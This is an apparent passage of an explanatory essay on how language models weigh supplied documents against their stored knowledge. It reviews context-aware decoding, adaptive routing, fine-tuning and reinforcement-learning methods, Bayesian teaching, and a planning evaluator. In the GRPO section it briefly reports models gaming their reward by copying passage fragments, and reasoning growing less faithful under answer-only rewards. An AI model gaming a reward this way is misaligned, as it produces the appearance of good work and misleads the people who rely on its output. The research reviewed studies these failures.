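Argentina has won the football World Cup three times, in 1978, 1986 and 2022. LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, answered "Two" even with a document listing all three years in its context. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, use this example to introduce context-aware decoding. At each word, the model computes its scores once with the document in the prompt and once without it, and combines them:

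final score = (1 + α) × score with the document − α × score without it

At α = 0 this is ordinary generation. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for tests of knowledge conflict. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes that calculating two sets of scores doubles the compute required.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Two" and "Three" are the only possible answers. Let L₀ be the log odds of "Three" without the document and L₁ the log odds with it. The formula then becomes

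final log odds = L₀ + (1 + α)(L₁ − L₀)

If L₀ is −3 and L₁ is −0.5, the document raises the probability of "Three" from 5 to 38 per cent, so the model still answers "Two". With α = 1, the final log odds are 2 and the probability of "Three" is 88 per cent.

The difference L₁ − L₀ is the weight the model gives the document. Context-aware decoding multiplies that weight and leaves the prior, L₀, unchanged. Without a document, the two sets of scores are identical, so the method cannot change the model's unaided answers. In this respect it is a clean repair of factor two, but the formula has no term for whether the document is true. A forged document that moved the scores by the same amount would also raise the probability of its false answer from 38 to 88 per cent.

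Shi and colleagues saw their largest gains with such documents. They used Longpre's passages with swapped names and counted the false answer in the passage as correct. LLaMA-30B gave that answer 9.6 per cent of the time with ordinary generation and 37.7 per cent with context-aware decoding. Its score on the original, true passages also rose, from 23.8 to 34.0 per cent, so ordinary generation had been underusing accurate evidence too. FLAN-T5, which had trained on these questions, scored up to 3 points lower on the true passages with context-aware decoding.

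Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested true and false documents separately in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*. They asked each model about each fact in three wordings and kept only the facts it got right every time or wrong every time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of their four models. Adaptive routing is their own method.

| Model | Method | Document right, memory wrong | Document wrong, memory right | Both right |
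|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary generation | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Context-aware decoding | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Adaptive routing | 75.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Ordinary generation | 91.3 | 5.3 | 82.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Context-aware decoding | 70.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Adaptive routing | 88.0 | 22.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary generation | 89.5 | 1.0 | 86.0 |
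| Qwen2.5 7B | Context-aware decoding | 25.8 | 0.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adaptive routing | 85.8 | 15.8 | 88.3 |

Context-aware decoding made these models worse even when the document was right. Much of the loss came from garbled wording, which counted as wrong because answers had to match the key exactly. Llama often kept writing after giving the answer, Qwen stopped early and wrote "Alexander" for Alexander Fleming, and Mistral sometimes produced rows of underscores. Mistral and Qwen also had little room to improve, since they already followed about nine in ten of the true documents. Amplifying a document's effect helps only when the document has moved the model towards the document's answer, but not far enough for the model to give it.

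A document that adds nothing can also cause problems. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) notes that small differences between the scores computed with and without the document can change one word and then the rest of the answer. It proposes a gate that uses the scores computed without the document whenever the document seems uninformative.

Adaptive routing uses a gate to choose between the document and the model's memory at each word. It compares the highest probability the model gives any word when it has the document with the highest when it doesn't. If the document raises that probability, the method amplifies the document's effect. Otherwise, it moves the scores back towards those the model gives from memory, by an amount that depends on how much the two sets of probabilities differ.

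This improved how well the models told true documents from false ones. Mistral and Qwen accepted slightly fewer true documents but kept far more right answers when the document was false, and Llama improved on both measures. Even so, the models gave the right answer against a false document in at most a third of cases.

The gate uses confidence as a proxy for reliability, which works when a model is more confident in its correct beliefs than in its false ones. The facts selected for this test probably favoured that pattern. If a model is very confident in an outdated claim, the gate may lead it to favour that claim over a true document. The high-confidence errors that Xu and colleagues studied would therefore be the hardest for this method to correct.

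### Training on altered documents

Fine-tuning can change how a model treats documents without requiring a second computation at every word. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (2022) introduced an early method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning, to teach models to follow a relevant document that contradicts their memory and ignore an irrelevant one. Before this training, Google's T5 and PaLM models often did neither, and larger versions were no better. The method added passages with altered facts and passages unrelated to the question to ordinary question sets. It improved both abilities across several types and sizes of model.

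A model trained this way learns to tell relevant text from irrelevant text, but not true text from false. Training rewards the model for accepting the altered passages, which are deliberately false, so it should make over-yielding more common whenever a false document is on topic.

Even teaching a model to select information by relevance can be hard. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that, in a simplified setting, fine-tuning taught a transformer to use information from its context, but not selectively. The model still did poorly when a counterfactual statement in the prompt was irrelevant to the question. Minder and colleagues avoided the problem by training models to obey an instruction about which source to use, but whoever writes the instruction then has to evaluate the sources.

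### Rewarding answers that follow the text

Most recent work uses reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several answers to one question and a program scores each one. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

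*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied this to 10,000 questions that GPT-4o had written from Wikidata facts. Some of the accompanying passages stated the answer plainly, while others required several steps of reasoning, mixed in unrelated text or contradicted a well-known fact. The model wrote a long answer and then a short one, and earned a reward if the short answer matched the passage. To score the long answer, the program replaced the passage with it and checked whether the model could still get the short answer right. With plain GRPO, the models learned to copy fragments of the passage, and Llama 3 8B's long answers scored 23.5 for quality, compared with 79.7 with the full method.

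After training, Llama 3 8B gave the passage's answer to 73.5 per cent of the questions in one counterfactual set, up from 49.2 per cent. Its score on ordinary questions with real, noisy search results rose from 31.1 to 40.9 per cent. The trained models did about as well as before on general questions without a passage. So the training changed how they used documents without noticeably changing their unaided answers, which is one of the two results a dissociation requires.

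However, part of the improvement was greater deference to the supplied text. GPT-4o answered 96.3 per cent of one set of questions correctly without a passage but followed a counterfactual passage only 47.5 per cent of the time, which Si and colleagues treat as a failing. It is a failing when the task is to summarize a contract, but someone who asked a factual question and retrieved a false page would be better off with the model that resisted. The gain on real search results is better evidence of improved reading, but it does not show whether the model got better at rejecting bad pages.

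Rewarding a model for its final answer can also make its reasoning less faithful to the evidence it is given, even as its answers become more accurate. In *GRACE* (2026), such a reward made a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights more accurate, but the share of its reasoning that a larger Qwen model judged faithful to the context fell from 67.7 to 63.6 per cent. Adding a reward for each faithful step raised both faithfulness and accuracy.

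*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes Knowledgeable-R1, a method in which a model practises answering a question from memory, answering it from a retrieved passage, and keeping its answer from memory while the passage is still in the prompt. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct, so the model loses reward if it is misled by a bad passage or ignores a helpful one. This encourages the model to learn which source to trust, which a reward for matching the text would not do.

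A model may also have to choose between documents that disagree, and training for one kind of conflict can damage performance on the other. *ReCon* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on both. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B on the ConflictBANK dataset, scored by how much the words in each answer overlap with the answer key.

| Training | Documents disagree with one another | Documents conflict with memory |
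|---|---|---|
| GRPO on both kinds together | 78.4 | 74.2 |
| GRPO on documents that disagree, then on conflicts with memory | 70.8 | 77.3 |
| GRPO in the opposite order | 79.7 | 69.2 |
| KCR, designed for documents that disagree | 82.2 | 74.6 |
| Trustworthy-Alignment, which rewards following the context | 77.8 | 73.3 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 74.8 | 78.2 |
| ReCon | 82.0 | 83.0 |

Training on one kind of conflict and then the other made the model worse at the first. Mixing them worked better, but the kind with the larger advantages then dominated the updates. One reason is that when every answer to a question fails, all the scores are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. ReCon tracks the average size of the advantages for each kind of conflict. When one kind's average falls behind, ReCon returns to questions where every attempt failed, picks a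 promising attempt, and generates new continuations from a point where the model's uncertainty rose sharply.

The improvement carried over to a second benchmark, RAMDocs, where the score for conflicts with memory was 58.0 with ReCon and 49.2 with plain GRPO. But a single score for these conflicts doesn't separate true documents accepted from false ones rejected. A model could raise it by getting better at telling true documents from false ones, or just by becoming more or less willing to accept documents in general, to suit the mix in the test.

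### Imitating a Bayesian reasoner

Training can also target how much a model revises its beliefs each time. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a task with an exact solution. In each of five rounds, a simulated user chooses among three flights and the model predicts the choice. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The model is not told how much the user cares about each of these, but it sees which flight the user chose after every round.

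There are 624 possible sets of preferences, few enough for a program to apply Bayes' theorem to all of them. This program, the Bayesian assistant, starts with every set equally likely and discards or downgrades those that fit the choices badly. It predicted 58 per cent of choices after one round and 81 per cent after five. Most of the language models barely improved after the first round. Llama 3 70B did best of the models, reaching 58 per cent after five rounds, and human volunteers reached 47 per cent.

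Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of each of three smaller models. One version learned to imitate an oracle that always picked the user's preferred flight, and the other learned to imitate the Bayesian assistant, including its mistakes. They then tested both versions, without further training, on hotel recommendations and on shopping for real products. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, where guessing would give about 33%.

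| Model | Teacher | Flights, after 1 round | Flights, after 5 rounds | Hotels, final round | Shopping, final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37 | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Oracle | 50 | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Bayesian assistant | 57 | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 36 | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| Llama 3 8B | Oracle | 48 | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| Llama 3 8B | Bayesian assistant | 57 | 75 | 65 | 70 |
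| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37 | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Oracle | 43 | 53 | 48 | 66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Bayesian assistant | 55 | 68 | 59 | 69 |

The Bayesian assistant makes mistakes but works better as a teacher than the oracle, which is always right. The oracle gives the right answer even in the first round, when nothing in the conversation supports it, so its examples do not show how a conclusion should depend on evidence. The Bayesian assistant's guesses always match what the evidence so far can support.

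The skill transferred, though only between tasks with the same structure, in which the model infers a person's tastes from a series of choices. Choosing hotels closely resembles choosing flights. Shopping is less similar, and the advantage over the oracle was smaller there, especially for Qwen.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, examined what the training had changed inside the same models. They used probes to decode the beliefs about the user encoded in Gemma's middle layers. These beliefs were closer to the Bayesian assistant's in the Bayesian-trained model than in the oracle-trained one. The researchers then fed the decoded beliefs into the assistant's formula for choosing a flight. This raised the Bayesian-trained model's agreement with the assistant only from 84 to 86 per cent. The oracle-trained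 model improved from 69 to 78 per cent, so it had encoded useful information about the user that it was not using.

Transplanting beliefs between the models gave a similar result. The test checked whether a model changed its recommendation when, and only when, an inserted belief called for a change, and guessing would score about 50 per cent. The oracle-trained model scored 52 per cent with its own beliefs and 61 per cent with the Bayesian-trained model's. The Bayesian-trained model scored 77 per cent with its own beliefs and 61 per cent with the oracle-trained model's. Bayesian training had therefore improved both the beliefs and their use. Both improvements concern evaluation in the two-factor sense, because the model forms its beliefs about the user from the context and does not recall them from its weights.

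This training addresses only half the problem of evidence-resistant false beliefs. The simulated users' choices are genuine evidence, so a model that learns to respond more strongly to evidence will nearly always do better. The task includes nothing like a forged article, and the model has no stored claim that conflicts with the evidence. Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced some choices with random ones, and agreement with the assistant fell when three of the five were random. But the models were given no indication of which choices were unreliable, so this did not test whether they could judge a source.

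It is also unclear whether the training changed the models' priors. When Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 people to act as users, the original models did well from the start, apparently because their priors favored common tastes such as a liking for cheap flights. The trained models improved with more evidence and the originals did not, but the Bayesian-trained models beat the originals in only some model families. The assistant they had imitated began with no assumptions about what people like, so the training may have improved their response to evidence while weakening a sensible prior, which would be a change in generation.

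*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) extends the approach to a Bayesian teacher that also chooses questions by their expected information gain. The student model, Llama 3.1 8B, trains only on synthetic conversations, none of them from the benchmark, so good benchmark results can't come from memorized examples.

### A separate evaluator for planning agents

The methods described so far all alter a single network that both recalls claims and judges evidence. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025) studied agents in which separate networks can do these two jobs. The agents learn by trial and error to act in a simulated world, and are not language models. They plan using a generator, a network that produces imagined future situations. An agent may use an imagined situation as an intermediate goal or practise on it as if it had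 happened.

Generators sometimes produce situations the agent can never reach, and an agent that relies on them makes what Zhao and colleagues call delusional plans. To prevent this, they add a second network, an evaluator, that rejects such situations. Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which includes this work, defines delusions as obviously false ideas that an agent is unable to reject. It names the generator after the brain's belief formation system and the evaluator after the brain's belief evaluation system.

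The main test world, SwordShieldMonster, is a grid with patches of deadly lava. The agent has to collect a sword and a shield before it meets a monster, and it can't put either down. Some imagined situations are impossible, such as a grid without the agent in it. Others are possible, but the agent can't reach them from its current situation. Once it has the sword, for example, it can never reach a situation where it has only the shield. A second world, RandDistShift, has the lava but not the sword and shield, so only the first kind of mistake occurs there.

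The evaluator is a small network that estimates how many steps the agent needs to get from its present situation s to a target g. After each step, to a new situation s′, it adjusts its estimate D towards

D(s, g) = 1 + D(s′, g)

D(s′, g) is 0 if s′ is the target and infinite if the episode ends at s′ without reaching the target. The estimate keeps growing for a target the agent can never reach. The network gives a probability for each number of steps, so the same evaluator can check whether a target is reachable in one step or in ten. The evaluator learns from the agent's behavior and requires no change to the generator.

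The main difficulty is the evaluator's training data. These agents usually learn about targets by looking back at situations they did reach. An evaluator trained only on those never encounters an impossible target, so it may judge one to be close by. Zhao and colleagues warn that such an evaluator is futile, because the agent can still favour hallucinated targets, and that more training of the same kind does not solve the problem. They therefore drew half of the training targets from the current episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter from the generator's own proposals, which include the kind of impossible targets the evaluator will have to reject.

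The researchers added the evaluator to three existing agents. Skipper chooses among several imagined waypoints, LEAP plans a chain of them, and Dyna practises on imagined next steps. They trained Skipper and LEAP on 50 grid layouts and then tested them on new ones, some of them harder. For Skipper, about 3 per cent of the generator's proposals in SwordShieldMonster were impossible and about 5 per cent were out of reach. Even such low rates matter, because a planner looks for the route it rates highest, and it can rate an impossible shortcut very highly. LEAP is especially vulnerable, since one bad waypoint ruins the whole chain. It failed so often on the 12-by-12 grid that the researchers moved it to a smaller one.

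With the evaluator, Skipper and LEAP made significantly fewer delusional plans and succeeded more often on the new layouts. LEAP gained more in RandDistShift than in SwordShieldMonster. Dyna, which skipped any practice step that the evaluator rated less than 5 per cent likely to be possible, learned more accurate values and performed significantly better on its training layouts. The paper shows these gains as curves over training, averaged over 20 runs per agent, and gives no single figure for them.

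The gains reflect better discrimination between good and bad waypoints. An evaluator that merely rejected more would also have discarded good ones, but Skipper's distance estimates became more accurate for both reachable and unreachable targets. Training the evaluator on more of the generator's proposals reduced its errors about impossible situations, and training it on more targets from other episodes reduced its errors about unreachable ones.

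This is the closest existing test of repairing factor two separately. The generator kept producing bad ideas, but the agents acted on fewer of them. The experiment shows a dissociation in only one direction, because nobody repaired the generator and checked the effect on the evaluator. The agents were also built with a separate generator and evaluator, so the experiment shows that such a repair can work, but not that a language model contains two processes to repair. All the results come from small grid worlds. Zhao and colleagues also adapted the evaluator to DreamerV2, a more general agent, but lacked the computing power to produce results.

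### Why a language model is harder to equip

In a planning agent, the generator produces a complete proposal, which the evaluator can inspect before the agent acts. A language model has no similar chance to inspect a claim between recalling it and using it, because the stored answer and the document's answer add to the same scores. Developers can have a second model check the finished text, but by then the false claim may have shaped all of the reasoning that led to that text.

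The planning evaluator also gets feedback automatically, because the agent either reaches the target or doesn't, and in these grids the researchers could calculate the right answer exactly. A model that reads an article about a new chief executive gets no such feedback. Someone has to supply the correct answer, as Knowledgeable-R1 did by using questions with known answers, and those answers go out of date.

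Rejection also does less harm in a grid, because an agent that discards a waypoint can get another or explore at random. By contrast, the vote among models that Xu and colleagues tried threw out many correct answers. A checker trained on the same web text as the model it checks is also likely to share many of its false beliefs. Training the checker on the model's own mistakes, as Zhao and colleagues did with their generator's, would require someone to identify those mistakes first.
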